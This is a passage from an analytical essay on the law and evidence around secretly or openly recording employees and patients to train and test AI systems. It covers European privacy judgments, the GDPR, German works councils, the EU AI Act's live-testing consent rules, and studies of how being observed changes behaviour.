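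California's legislature went further in 2025 with SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required advance notice of automated employment decisions and limited employers' reliance on them for discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that it was too broad. Another California proposal, AB 1018, would regulate automated decisions and require bias testing. It was still a bill when Carlton Fields described it in summer 2026.

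California's AB 1221, the proposal most relevant to Meta's programme, would have required employers to give written notice at least 30 days before introducing a workplace surveillance tool, but it did not pass in 2025. Thirty days' notice would have given Meta's employees time to examine the software and raise objections before it recorded anything, though Meta would still have made the final decision.

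## European rules on covert monitoring and live testing

An American employer can satisfy most of the monitoring laws in the previous section by telling its staff they are being monitored. European employers also need a good enough reason for the monitoring, however clearly they announce it. Three judgments from 2017 and 2019 set limits on watching employees. The EU's data protection law and its new AI Act add duties to inform people and, for some live tests, to get their consent.

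### Bărbulescu: messages on a work account

A private company in Romania employed Bogdan Bărbulescu as a sales engineer and asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, then accused him of using the account for personal messages. When he denied it, managers showed him a 45-page transcript of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

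Bărbulescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. The Convention binds states, so the judges had to decide whether Romania's courts had protected him from his employer. A first panel found no violation in 2016, and Chatzinikolaou (2017) writes that many feared the court had given up on privacy at work. In September 2017 the court's Grand Chamber reversed that decision by eleven votes to six, according to the press release *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017).

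The Grand Chamber listed what national courts must consider when an employee challenges monitoring:

- whether the employer told the employee beforehand that it might monitor communications, and in what way;
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results;
- whether it had a legitimate reason, which must be stronger if it reads the content of messages;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
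- what the monitoring led to for the employee;
- whether there were safeguards, especially against reading messages without warning.

Romania lost mainly because its courts had not checked these points. The court's question-and-answer sheet, *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), explains that the Romanian courts failed to determine whether the company had given Bărbulescu prior notice that it might monitor his communications. He knew that the company banned private use, but an employee can know private messages are banned without knowing that someone will read them.

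### López Ribalda: hidden cameras at the checkout

In 2009 a Spanish supermarket found that its stock did not match its sales, with losses of roughly €8,000 to €25,000 a month. It told staff about the visible cameras it installed at the doors but not about the hidden ones at the checkouts. After ten days of filming it dismissed 14 employees for theft. Five of them took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that Spanish law had entitled them to notice.

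The supermarket employees lost their privacy claim by 14 votes to three (Chatzinikolaou, 2019). The Grand Chamber accepted that the employer had ignored its legal duty to give notice, but found a "weighty justification" for doing so (quoted in CGLJ's *European Court Holds Secret Surveillance Did Not Violate Employees’ Privacy*, 2019). The supermarket had reasonable grounds to suspect serious theft by several people acting together. It filmed for a short time in an area open to the public, and few people watched the footage. The employees also could have complained under Spain's data protection law, but had not done so.

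In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the judges tried to keep this exception narrow. They said that slight suspicion of wrongdoing did not justify hidden cameras, and that an employer could skip prior notice only for an overriding reason involving important public or private interests.

### The German keylogger

The third case is closest to the recording of computer use for AI training. A web developer had worked for a German IT company since 2011. In April 2015 the company told its staff it would log all internet traffic and the use of its systems. It then installed a keylogger on the developer's work computer, which recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The recordings suggested he had worked on private projects, including a computer game, during working hours. He admitted some private use, which he said was mostly during breaks, and the company dismissed him.

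On 27 July 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a company could not use secret recordings of an employee's keystrokes against him. *Überwachung mittels Keylogger* (2017) reports the court's holding that an employer may not secretly record all of an employee's keystrokes unless concrete facts point to a crime or another serious breach of duty by that employee. The company had no such suspicion, and the private computer use he had admitted was not enough to dismiss him without a prior warning.

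The monitoring was less clearly secret than the holding suggests. Global Compliance News (2017) reports that the company informed its employees of the practice. More specifically, according to the Baden-Württemberg data protection authority in *Bundesarbeitsgericht* (2017), the company told staff that it would log the use of its systems and check all internet activity. Few people would conclude from this true but vague notice that software was capturing their passwords as they typed, so the keylogger remained covert. The court also held that the developer's failure to protest did not in itself amount to consent.

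The judges allowed some monitoring without suspicion. An employer may, for example, openly check random samples of browser histories to deter misuse. However, it may not keep employees under constant surveillance, according to *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit* (Schreiner, 2018).

### Could AI training ever excuse secrecy?

In both the Spanish and the German judgment, the accepted reason for secrecy is a well-founded suspicion of serious wrongdoing, since telling the suspects would defeat the investigation. The secrecy also ends when the employer catches someone or stops looking.

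Training an AI system has neither feature. The engineers or nurses it learns from are not suspected of wrongdoing, and the developer has a reason to keep recording because models usually improve with more examples. A company can also pay contractors, ask for volunteers or tell its staff about the recording, and having these alternatives makes it harder to argue that secrecy was necessary.

A developer could reasonably reply that these cases ended in dismissals, whereas nobody loses a job because a model learned from her keystrokes. This helps the developer, since the Bărbulescu test considers the consequences for the employee, but they are only one factor, and the court treated the reading of private messages as an intrusion in itself. A developer could also reply that people work differently when they know they are being recorded. That might justify withholding the dates of a test, as it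 can under the American research rules, but it would hardly justify concealing the existence of a programme that runs for years.

I therefore expect a European court to reject secret recording to train a model, though the judgments do not address it directly. The outcome is less certain for a short, secret test of a finished model with no names in the log, but the employer would still have to explain why a general warning months ahead would have spoiled the test.

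### Finding a legal basis under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018 and covers almost any electronic handling of personal data, meaning information relating to an identifiable person. It settles whether a triage level is information about the nurse or only about the patient, which was unclear under American research rules. In *Nowak* (2017), a case on exam scripts, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments relate to both the candidate and the examiner. By the same reasoning, a triage level stored with a nurse's login is personal data about both the nurse and the patient.

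An organisation needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. Four could matter for silent observation:

- the person has consented;
- the processing is necessary for a contract with that person;
- it is necessary for a public task laid down in law;
- it is necessary for the organisation's legitimate interests, and the person's own interests do not outweigh them.

An employment contract is a poor legal basis for training a model on a nurse's data, because her employer can pay and manage her without doing so. A private company would more likely rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in a 2024 opinion that this basis can cover developing AI models. But the company must show that it needs the data and that its interest isn't outweighed by the interests or rights of the people observed, which depends partly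 on what they could reasonably expect. They can also object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Public hospitals can't rely on legitimate interests for their public tasks.

Using patients' records requires a second justification because health data is specially protected. The options include explicit consent, medical care, and research under a law with suitable safeguards. Depending on national law, a hospital may be able to test a triage model without asking each patient for consent. A vendor will find it much harder to justify using the same records to build a product.

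### What people must be told, and when

An organisation that has a legal basis for using personal data must still inform the people concerned. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require it to tell them who is using their data, for what purpose and on what legal basis, who will receive it, how long the organisation will keep it, and what rights they have. The two articles differ in when the organisation must provide this information and, above all, in their exceptions.

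| | Article 13 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Data collected from the person | Data obtained from somewhere else |
| Deadline | When the organisation collects the data | Within a reasonable period, at most a month |
| Exception if the person already has the information | Yes | Yes |
| Exception if informing people is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | No | Yes, especially for research |
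| Exception if informing people would seriously impair the purpose | No | Yes |

Regulators' guidelines treat data collected by observing someone, such as by camera or tracking software, as collected from that person. Keystroke recording therefore falls under Article 13 of the GDPR, which has no exception for secrecy. Countries can restrict the duty to inform people by law, for example to allow criminal investigations, but a company can't create its own exception because it wants to observe natural behaviour.

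The man at the triage desk gives his symptoms to get treated. If the hospital later wants to use them for another purpose, such as training a vendor's model, Article 13 requires it to tell him first. Article 14 covers what his daughter reports about his drinking, because the hospital got that information from her. If the vendor decides for itself how to use the log, it must also inform the people in it. The vendor could claim that this would take disproportionate effort, since it has no address for thousands of emergency patients. It would then have to protect them in other ways, including by publishing the information it would have given them.

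European law allows general notice mainly as a fallback for people whom an organisation cannot reasonably reach, and a hospital can reach its own nurses.

### Can an employee consent freely?

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it at any time. European regulators doubt that employees can usually meet the first condition. Their 2017 opinion on data processing at work concluded that employees are almost never in a position to give, refuse or withdraw consent freely, because they depend on the employer. The argument runs:

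1. Consent is free only if a person can refuse without suffering for it.
2. An employer controls pay, shifts, promotion and dismissal.
3. An employee therefore cannot be confident that a refusal will cost her nothing, whatever the employer promises.
4. So her agreement does not reliably show that she was willing.

In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined the Greek arm of the accounting firm PwC €150,000, partly for telling employees that it relied on their consent when it was processing their data on a different legal basis.

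An employee is freer to refuse a job than to refuse monitoring once she has it. She could compare the job with others before taking it, but a request to record her keystrokes comes when she already has a manager and relies on her salary to pay a mortgage. Accepting the job also didn't require her to trust a promise that saying no is harmless. These differences are reasons to doubt the objection that, if she can't freely consent to monitoring, she couldn't have freely accepted the job either, even though the law holds her to that contract.

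A better reply is that the employer can make the third premise false. The regulators' 2020 guidelines on consent give the example of a film crew working in part of an office. Employees' consent can be valid if those who do not want to appear can work at equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming, without penalty. A hospital could offer nurses similar protection by having an independent researcher collect their answers, as suggested earlier. German law also accepts that consent may be voluntary if the employee benefits from it or shares the employer's aim.

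If regulators reject consent as a legal basis, the employer will probably turn to legitimate interests. A nurse would then lose her right to agree or refuse beforehand, doubtful as that right was, and could only object after the fact. Protecting her from pressure to agree should not take away her chance to refuse. An employer can avoid this by relying on legitimate interests and still promising to leave out anyone who objects, without asking for a reason. This would also help it show that it had taken employees' interests seriously.

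### Agreement with a works council

In Germany, employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which has legal rights against the employer whether or not there is a union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" as "capable of". An employer that promised to use keystrokes only for AI training would therefore still need the council's agreement, because a manager could use them to see who was working.

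If the employer and the works council cannot agree, a conciliation board with an independent chair decides. The council can go to court to stop an employer that goes ahead without an agreement or a board decision. Since 2021 the law has also presumed that a council needs an expert when it has to assess AI, and the employer pays for the expert. If Meta's American staff had had these powers, they might have got the pause button before the recording started.

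The works council's agreement is required only if the recording can be tied to the employer. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer could not see what they typed, so the court found no monitoring by the employer that would require the council's agreement. A vendor might try to use the same argument for a training programme by keeping the recordings from the employer, but this would be harder if the employer had installed the recorder and employees could not switch it off.

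The Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that agreements between employers and works councils must comply with the GDPR's general principles, and that judges can review them fully. A works council therefore can't authorise recording that would otherwise be disproportionate. The case concerned a company that had moved employee data into cloud software under such an agreement.

A majority of a works council may accept monitoring terms that a particular nurse dislikes, and patients and bystanders have no vote. The Works Constitution Act does not apply to public hospitals or to church-run hospitals, which are common in Germany. Their staff have other representative bodies, under separate rules.

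### The AI Act's duty to tell workers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 26(7) appears to give the triage nurses part of what they need. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, employers must tell affected staff and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The article requires neither consent nor an opt-out.

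The duty also applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and its employment entry includes systems intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, reads the Commission's draft guidelines as treating worker management as a high-risk category in its own right. But the classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and software that records keystrokes to train an office agent is not intended to evaluate anyone. A simple recorder may not be an AI system at all. If the employer later used AI to rank employees from the recordings, that use would be high-risk and the duty would apply.

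The triage model is high-risk for a different reason, since Annex III lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems. Once a hospital starts using the model, it would probably have to tell the nurses. Article 26(11) adds a duty to tell patients if the system makes or helps make decisions about them. A silent model does neither, so this duty would begin only when the hospital switched on the display.

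Article 2(11) of the Act allows countries to keep laws that are more favourable to workers, so German works councils keep all their existing powers. *Recital 92*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that employers' existing duties to inform and consult staff continue.

### Research, development and the live-testing exception

Most silent observation takes place before anyone uses the AI system, and much of it falls outside the EU AI Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI system before it goes on the market or into service. Collecting triage decisions to train a model is development, so the GDPR would regulate it but the Act would not.

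The exclusion has an exception. "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered", according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For high-risk systems, Article 60 then sets conditions. Among other things, the developer must:

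- submit a testing plan to the national authority and get its approval, which in most countries it can assume after 30 days of silence;
- register the test;
- finish within six months, or twelve if it notifies the authority and explains why;
- make sure that people can reverse or disregard the system's predictions;
- obtain informed consent from the subjects of the test.

To obtain consent under Article 61, the developer must explain the test's aims, its length and any inconvenience, and tell people that they can refuse or leave without detriment and without giving a reason. It must document their consent and give them a copy. Under Article 60, people who leave can demand immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but leaving does not affect what the developer has already done with it.

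The European rules on live testing have no consent waiver like the one available to an American ethics committee. Only law enforcement agencies may test without consent, and only if asking for it would prevent the test. The test and its outcome must have no negative effect on the subjects, and the agency must delete their data afterwards.

These two provisos describe a well-run silent trial almost exactly. Many hospitals could argue that asking for consent would ruin the sample, that an unseen prediction harms nobody and that they will delete the log. But lawmakers wrote this exception into the Act only for the police, so it is hard to argue that they meant it to cover hospitals too.

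### Is a silently scored patient a "subject"?

The hospital can still argue that it needs no consent from its patients because they are not subjects of the test. The Act defines a subject only as a person "who participates in testing in real-world conditions", and a man with chest pain might not seem to be participating in a test when a hidden model analyses his pulse.

Several provisions support the hospital. Consent must cover the arrangements for reversing or disregarding the system's predictions, which makes little sense when nobody acts on them. *Recital 141*, on the European Commission's site, justifies the safeguards by the "possible consequences of such testing on individuals", and a silent model has few such consequences. The hospital could also argue that the trial does not test the model for its intended purpose, which is to advise a nurse. In that case, the trial would not count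 as real-world testing and might fall under the general exclusion for development.

The police exception, however, suggests that a test need not affect someone for her to count as a subject under the Act. It covers tests with no negative effect on people, yet still calls those people subjects. The right to have personal data deleted also suggests that the drafters were thinking about people's data as well as their treatment. And if developers could avoid Article 60 just by keeping the output hidden, they could run the largest tests without approval or consent.

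On balance I think the patient whose case the model scores is a subject, and a careful hospital should plan on that basis. The nurse is harder to classify because the model does not assess her, but if the test compares the model's answers with hers, the test could not take place without her. Articles 60 and 61 have applied only since August 2026, and I know of no court that has ruled on either question.

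Article 60 covers only testing done before a system goes on the market or into service. If the triage hospital has bought a finished product already on the market, its silent trial probably falls outside the article, and the hospital must look to the GDPR and medical law for the rules that apply.

### Medical devices and cars

A triage model that helps staff decide on treatment will usually also be a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has its own rules for clinical investigations, meaning systematic studies of a device's safety or performance involving human subjects. The rules normally require informed consent and an ethics review, with extra protection for children and for adults who cannot decide for themselves.

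In an emergency, researchers may include a patient first and ask for consent afterwards, but only if taking part could directly benefit that patient, among other conditions. A silent model offers no direct benefit because nobody reads its answer in time to help the patient. The exception, written for unconscious patients, would therefore not cover silent trials, even though they are the safest kind. The regulation also describes a subject as someone who participates, so hospitals face the same uncertainty about people who contribute only data.

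A newer provision, Article 60a, lets countries set up their own schemes for live testing of high-risk AI in vehicles and some other products. Those schemes must require the consent of the subjects. No company could run such a test if every driver whose car appeared on a test vehicle's cameras counted as a subject, so regulators will presumably read the word more narrowly. That would give hospitals a useful precedent for reading it narrowly too.

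### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 60a comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. Its main purpose was to postpone most duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Cooley, a law firm, puts the delay at 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and 12 months for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

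The Omnibus also extended Article 60 beyond the Annex III uses to AI in medical devices and several other regulated products. It did not change the consent requirements in Article 61 or postpone the rules on live testing, which became applicable on 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*).

| Duty | In force in December 2026? |
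|---|---|
| Inform people under GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | Yes, since May 2018 |
| Get a German works council's agreement to monitoring equipment | Yes |
| Get consent for live tests under AI Act Articles 60 and 61 | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Tell workers about high-risk AI under Article 26(7) | No: from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Tell people that AI assists decisions about them under Article 26(11) | No: from 2 December 2027 |

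Because the rules take effect in this order, a developer that tests a triage model on patients today needs their consent if they are subjects of the test, but the AI Act does not yet require a hospital to tell its nurses when it puts a finished model into full use. The delay also gives developers less reason to follow Article 60. A test that breaks the article's conditions no longer counts as a test, and the system may then count as being in service, but most of the duties that would follow do not apply until December 2027.

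### A keystroke recorder in Germany

Suppose a software company in Munich with 2,000 employees and a works council wants to install a recorder like Meta's that captures keystrokes, clicks and screenshots to train an office agent.

An employer that secretly tests an AI system on its staff will almost certainly break the law. In its 2017 keylogger judgment, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled against an employer that had covertly monitored a web developer without a concrete suspicion of serious wrongdoing. The same reasoning applies directly to an employer that is running a test and suspects nobody. Article 13 of the GDPR has no exception that would allow the employer to keep the test secret. A vague email about logging would not be enough, since the employer in the keylogger case had sent one and still lost.

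Even after a full announcement, the company still needs a legal basis. German employment law has traditionally allowed employers to process data that is necessary for the job. According to Mondaq's *Digital Surveillance In The Workplace*, this means the processing must be proportionate; otherwise, the employer needs the employee's consent. Training a commercial agent is not necessary for anyone's job, and a 2023 Court of Justice ruling on teachers' video lessons in the state of Hesse has cast doubt on whether the German provision is still valid. The company would therefore probably rely on legitimate interests.

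The company has a real interest in building a better agent, but constantly recording every keystroke is among the most intrusive forms of monitoring, and the company could learn much of the same from volunteers. Its interest would therefore probably not justify compulsory recording. The screenshots will also sometimes show a colleague's illness or union membership. These are specially protected data, and a commercial interest is not a ground for processing them.

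The works council can delay the programme regardless of what the lawyers conclude. It could demand a list of permitted apps, filtering on the employee's own machine, time for employees to review and delete recordings before training, and a ban on using the recordings in appraisals. The company would also have to assess the privacy risks in writing before it began. A programme with those limits has a reasonable chance of being lawful if participation is voluntary and managers never learn who declined, though it would produce fewer recordings than Meta's did.

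The AI Act adds little at this stage, because the recording is part of development and the recorder is not meant to evaluate staff. Article 60 will apply to any later company tests of the finished agent on live office work only if the agent has a high-risk use, such as allocating tasks according to people's behaviour, and most form-filling agents have no such use.

Fines for serious breaches of the GDPR can be far larger than New York's maximum of $3,000. They can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2020 the Hamburg data protection authority fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million for keeping detailed notes on employees' illnesses, families and beliefs at a service centre in Nuremberg. The notes came to light when a configuration error made them visible across the company for several hours.

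German law is less effective when the recording takes place in another country. If the Munich company's American parent records only its American staff, messages from Munich will still appear on their screens, and the works council has no say over computers in California. But the GDPR requires the Munich company to have a lawful basis for the personal data it sends its parent every day, and to tell its employees who receives that data and for what purposes. An employee in Munich could therefore ask her employer whether her messages are training the parent's model, and complain to the Bavarian regulator if it will not answer.

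## Whether disclosure changes the behaviour that is recorded

The practical argument for recording people secretly is that disclosure distorts the data. People who know they are being recorded may behave differently, which researchers call reactivity. If people can also refuse, those who agree may differ from those who don't, which causes selection bias. Research rules allow secrecy for these reasons only within limits, and experiments can test whether disclosure and consent have these effects.

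Most of the experiments measured how people react to a human observer. An AI system that runs unseen may well provoke a weaker reaction, so the results are a better guide to what kinds of change a hospital or company should expect than to how large those changes will be.

### The lighting experiments at Hawthorne

Reactivity is often called the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric telephone-equipment factory near Chicago. From 1924 to 1927, engineers there varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled switches and wound coils of wire. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the women knew someone was studying them.

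Nobody had properly analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and most scholars believed it no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, traced it to archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Every lighting change took effect on a Monday, and output rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same. Output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before them, but this difference disappeared after adjusting for room and month.

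Levitt and List call the familiar account of the Hawthorne lighting experiments "entirely fictional". They did find weak signs of a subtler effect, since output responded slightly more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to daylight. A developer who wants to keep a recording secret therefore needs evidence from the kind of work it plans to record, not just a reference to Hawthorne.

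### Clean hands in front of an auditor

Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, which send auditors to check how often staff clean their hands. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) compared two hospital units with and without auditors over eight months. An electronic system logged every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers and tracked where the auditors went.

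| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| Within sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| Within sight, 1–5 minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| Within sight, one week earlier | 1.07 |

Staff used the hallway dispensers much more when an auditor could see them, but use inside patients' rooms did not change significantly. The electronic system was counting the whole time, so the increase came from the auditor's visible presence rather than the recording.

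Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, found much the same in a German intensive care unit. The hospital replaced its dispensers with ones that reported each use over Wi-Fi, and gave staff six months to get used to them. A student then openly observed two rooms at a time in ten morning sessions. While the student watched, staff disinfected their hands on 70% of the occasions when World Health Organization guidelines require it. Immediately after each session, they went back to their previous rate.

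Rahe and colleagues estimate from the dispenser counts that staff met the guidelines only about 53% of the time when nobody was watching. The real figure may be nearer 47%, because they assumed that disinfections fell by 24% without the student present, but the averages they report fell by a third, from 3.9 per patient per hour with the student present to 2.6 on other days.

Recorded hand hygiene compliance also depended on who was watching. A hygiene specialist whom the staff knew well had recorded 80–85% compliance in the same unit over the years. Reactions to being observed also differ between professions. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compares 3,047 matched pairs of open and covert observations. Compliance was 78% when observation was open and 55% when it was covert, a gap that was 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for physicians.

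A hospital that tested its triage model while a supervisor stood beside the desk could expect a similar distortion. Software that logs the triage level a nurse types is more like the Wi-Fi dispenser, which staff had used for months and which recorded their use without a visible observer.

Hand cleaning is also unusually easy to improve on demand. According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the effect of being watched is influenced by how easy it is to comply and how low compliance was to begin with. A nurse can't become a better judge of chest pain because she is being watched, but she can take a pulse she would otherwise have skipped or choose a higher urgency level to be safe.

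### Doctors who returned to normal

Unlike the intensive care staff, who relaxed when the observer left, doctors in Tanzania relaxed while the observer was still in the room. In *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, Leonard and Masatu (2006) interviewed patients straight after their consultations to measure how many of the recommended questions and examinations each doctor completed. This method also let them measure quality before any observer arrived.

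*Using the Hawthorne effect to examine the gap* (Leonard and Masatu, 2008) reports on 320 patients at 11 health facilities, 211 of whom saw one of 12 observed doctors. When a doctor from the research team sat down in the consulting room, quality rose by 13 percentage points. It then fell steadily and was close to its old level by the 10th to 15th patient. Quality did not change among unobserved doctors at the same facilities. Leonard and Masatu think the effect wore off because the observer gave no feedback and had no power over the doctors.

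The research team also had a larger sample of 80 doctors and more than 1,100 consultations. Most doctors ordered more laboratory tests when the observer was new, but those at one organisation ordered fewer. The team already suspected this organisation of ordering tests that patients' symptoms didn't justify. Its manager later explained that it had asked doctors to order more tests to look for undetected conditions, and the patients were paying for these tests. When observed, the doctors apparently acted more in line with what they considered proper.

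If a hospital compares a model with doctors who are taking extra care because they know they are being observed, it will underestimate how much the model could improve on ordinary care. Training a model on that extra care may be useful, but the model might also learn a pace that no doctor with a full waiting room could sustain.

### Workers who hid their shortcuts

Unlike the Tanzanian doctors, who had little to fear from the observer, workers at a huge mobile phone factory in southern China worried about what their managers would see and had learned to hide their best methods. For *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines for a month as ordinary recruits. Only three senior managers at the plant knew who they were.

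Experienced workers soon taught the students "a ton of little tricks" that made the work faster, easier or safer. They also taught them to switch to the official method whenever a manager or customer came into view, and lookouts warned the line when someone was coming. In one task, workers put bar-code stickers on metal covers. The official method took both hands and a separate movement for each label, and one student judged the workers' own method to be at least four times as fast.

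The workers were paid a flat rate, so they earned nothing extra for speed. They said that explaining a better method to managers took too much effort and that using one openly could get them into trouble. The official records also became less reliable. One student noticed that a worker wrote 240 units on the line's whiteboard hour after hour without checking the computer that held the real count.

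Bernstein then randomly chose two of the 16 lines producing a similar product and hung curtains around them. Each line had a day and a night shift, so the experiment compared four curtained line-shifts with 28 others for five months. Output on the curtained lines rose from an average of 216 defect-free units an hour to 240, while the others stayed at about 218. Output also rose on the curtained night shifts, where workers believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing and so had no reason to feel specially studied.

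The curtains hid the workers and also kept out passers-by who distracted them. Workers attributed the gain about equally to fewer distractions, the freedom to fix small problems and the freedom to try new ideas. Only two lines in one factory had curtains, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other workplaces.

Concealment harms a training set more than self-consciousness does. If a company openly films a line like this one to train a robot, the robot will learn the slow official method. More footage won't help, because the shortcuts never appear in it. Waiting won't help either, because the factory's workers were still hiding things after years of being watched. A model trained on the whiteboard would predict a steady 240 units an hour, even though the line sped up and slowed down.

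This is the best evidence here for secrecy, since the students could hardly have learned the tricks as known observers. But workers described their hidden methods in great detail in interviews after the students had revealed who they were. The factory's computers also kept counting output behind the curtains. The workers could accept this record of how much they made, but objected to supervisors seeing their methods.

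A developer might be able to openly record the shortcuts workers take if managers could not see the recordings and nobody was punished for breaking the official procedure, but workers would have to believe in those protections. A Meta employee who remembers that anyone in the company could open the recordings would have good reason to doubt them.

### People who teach the AI on purpose

At the factory, workers changed their behaviour because of what managers might do. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool at Washington University in St. Louis tested whether people also change it because of what an AI might learn.

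The study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers they consider unfair.

For the first experiment in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) analysed data from 213 people. Each person accepted or rejected 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam as a reminder. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the other 103 people did. The two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 or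 more.

To test whether participants had rejected unfair offers only to get better offers for themselves later, the researchers told some people in a second experiment that only others would face the AI they trained. These people also rejected more unfair offers.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, *PNAS*, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People gave up money to make the AI fairer, whether or not they would benefit. Some returned for another session in which their choices no longer trained anything, and they continued to reject unfair offers more often. The researchers suggest that the behaviour had become a habit.

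People in both groups knew they were in an experiment, so the difference came from learning what the data was for. This is awkward for anyone writing a notice, because the fact employees most need to know, that the recordings will train a model, is also the one most likely to change the data. Stating it honestly might prompt people to teach the model, while a vague warning that an employer may monitor computer use probably wouldn't.

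The sums at stake were tiny, however. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. A nurse who recorded the wrong triage level to influence a model would risk a patient's safety, and few nurses would do that, though some might in borderline cases. For example, if a nurse thought the department regularly kept older patients waiting too long, she could assign more of them level 2 instead of level 3.

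The effect of disclosure may also depend on whether people change their behaviour intuitively or deliberately. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) investigates this question with three more experiments. A nurse with a queue of patients has little time to work out what each decision will teach a model, but could still respond intuitively.

A model trained on such data learns what people think it should do instead of what they normally do. That could be an improvement if the model is meant to make fair offers, but not if it is meant to predict how people will respond to them. People also do not always teach a model to be fairer. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours of its launch. The bargaining experiments did not test what people would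 teach an AI they expected to take their jobs.

### An illustrative run-in period

If reactivity fades, an organisation can announce the recording, wait for people to get used to it and discard the early data. This is called a run-in period. The following figures are invented to show how it works.

Suppose triage nurses normally complete 60% of the recommended checks. On the day the hospital announces its silent model, they complete 80%, so the recorded figure is 20 percentage points too high. Suppose also that the excess fades exponentially:

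error on day t = d × exp(−t/k)

Here d is the starting error of 20 points, and k, which sets how fast it fades, is 10 days. The error then halves about every seven days. The average error between day a and day b is:

mean error = d × k × [exp(−a/k) − exp(−b/k)] / (b − a)

- For days 0 to 30, this gives 200 × (1 − 0.050) / 30, or about 6.3 points.
- For days 20 to 50, it gives 200 × (0.135 − 0.007) / 30, or about 0.9 points.

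Both periods provide 30 days of data, but waiting 20 days removes most of the error. Keeping all 50 days of data would work less well, leaving an average error of about 4 points.

The calculation holds only if the effect fades to nothing. If 5 of the 20 points were permanent, the average error for days 20 to 50 would be about 5.6 points, and no run-in could bring it below 5. Hidden shortcuts and deliberate teaching could both leave a permanent error.

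The assumption also fails if something keeps renewing the effect. In the German intensive care unit, staff reacted each time the student came back. If a weekly reminder returned the triage nurses to the full 20 points, the average error would be about 14 points however long the hospital waited. Waiting for the effect to fade can therefore conflict with good disclosure, because a repeated notice such as Delaware's daily one could stop employees from getting used to the monitoring. People would probably react less to the fiftieth notice than to the first, but a hospital shouldn't take that for granted.

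Calendar days may also be the wrong unit. By day 20, a nurse who works two shifts a week has had far less time to get used to the system than a full-time colleague, and one who joined on day 19 has had almost none. The Tanzanian effect faded over 10 to 15 patients, which suggests counting each person's own cases. The hospital also can't know d or k beforehand, so it has to estimate them from its data and should keep waiting if the figures are still falling on day 20.

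### Who agrees to be recorded

A run-in does nothing about people who refuse. If the hospital records only those who consent, the error in its average is:

error = share refusing × (average for consenters − average for refusers)

Suppose 30% of nurses refuse to be observed, and those who consent complete 80% of the recommended checks while those who refuse complete 70%. The true average is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 77%. The hospital observes only the nurses who consent, so it measures 80%, which is 3 percentage points too high.

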